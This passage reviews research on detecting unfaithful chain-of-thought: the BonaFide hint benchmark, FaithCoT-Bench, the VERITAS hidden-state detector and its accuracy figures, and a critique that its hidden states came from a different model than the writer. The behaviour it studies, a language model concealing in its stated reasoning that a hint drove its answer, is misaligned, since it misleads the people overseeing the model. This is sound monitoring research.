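A test with better labels would use reasoning whose cause the experimenters know. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use one such test, BonaFide, alongside FaithCoT-Bench. Each question in BonaFide, a benchmark by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, comes with a misleading hint. BonaFide keeps only cases where the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and it counts the reasoning as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint.

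The VERITAS system uses a method called the Jacobian lens to estimate which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce later. It compares faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same question and picks out the words more strongly associated with the faithful version. A simple classifier then takes the strength of those associations across layers and stages of the reasoning as input. In BonaFide, the useful words included "text", "provided" and "assess".

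Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful examples, so a detector that labels every example "faithful" scores 0.5. The CIE-Scorer results use ordinary accuracy, on which such a detector can score well if most examples are faithful. In FaithCoT-Bench as a whole, 68 per cent of the LogiQA examples are labelled "faithful". If Shen and colleagues' examples had the same mix, labelling every example "faithful" would almost match CIE-Scorer's 69 per cent.

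VERITAS had a balanced accuracy of 0.852 on BonaFide and between 0.641 and 0.768 on the four parts of FaithCoT-Bench when it used hidden states from Qwen3 4B. It reached 0.884 on BonaFide with Llama 3.1 8B. Language models that judged only the text did much worse, at 0.581 and 0.425, although they were small.

However, most of the hidden states came from a model other than the one that had done the reasoning. Ten models wrote the BonaFide examples, and the writers in FaithCoT-Bench included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wang and colleagues fed the finished text to Qwen3 or Llama and recorded that second model's states. Those states can't contain anything that GPT-4o mini computed but left out of its text. VERITAS may still be a useful warning system, because a model reading a piece of reasoning may detect signs that it is unfaithful. Wang and colleagues could test whether the writer's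 own computation adds anything by using Llama's hidden states to detect unfaithful reasoning, both in text that Llama wrote and in text by the other models. If detection were no better on Llama's own reasoning, the signal would probably be coming from the text.
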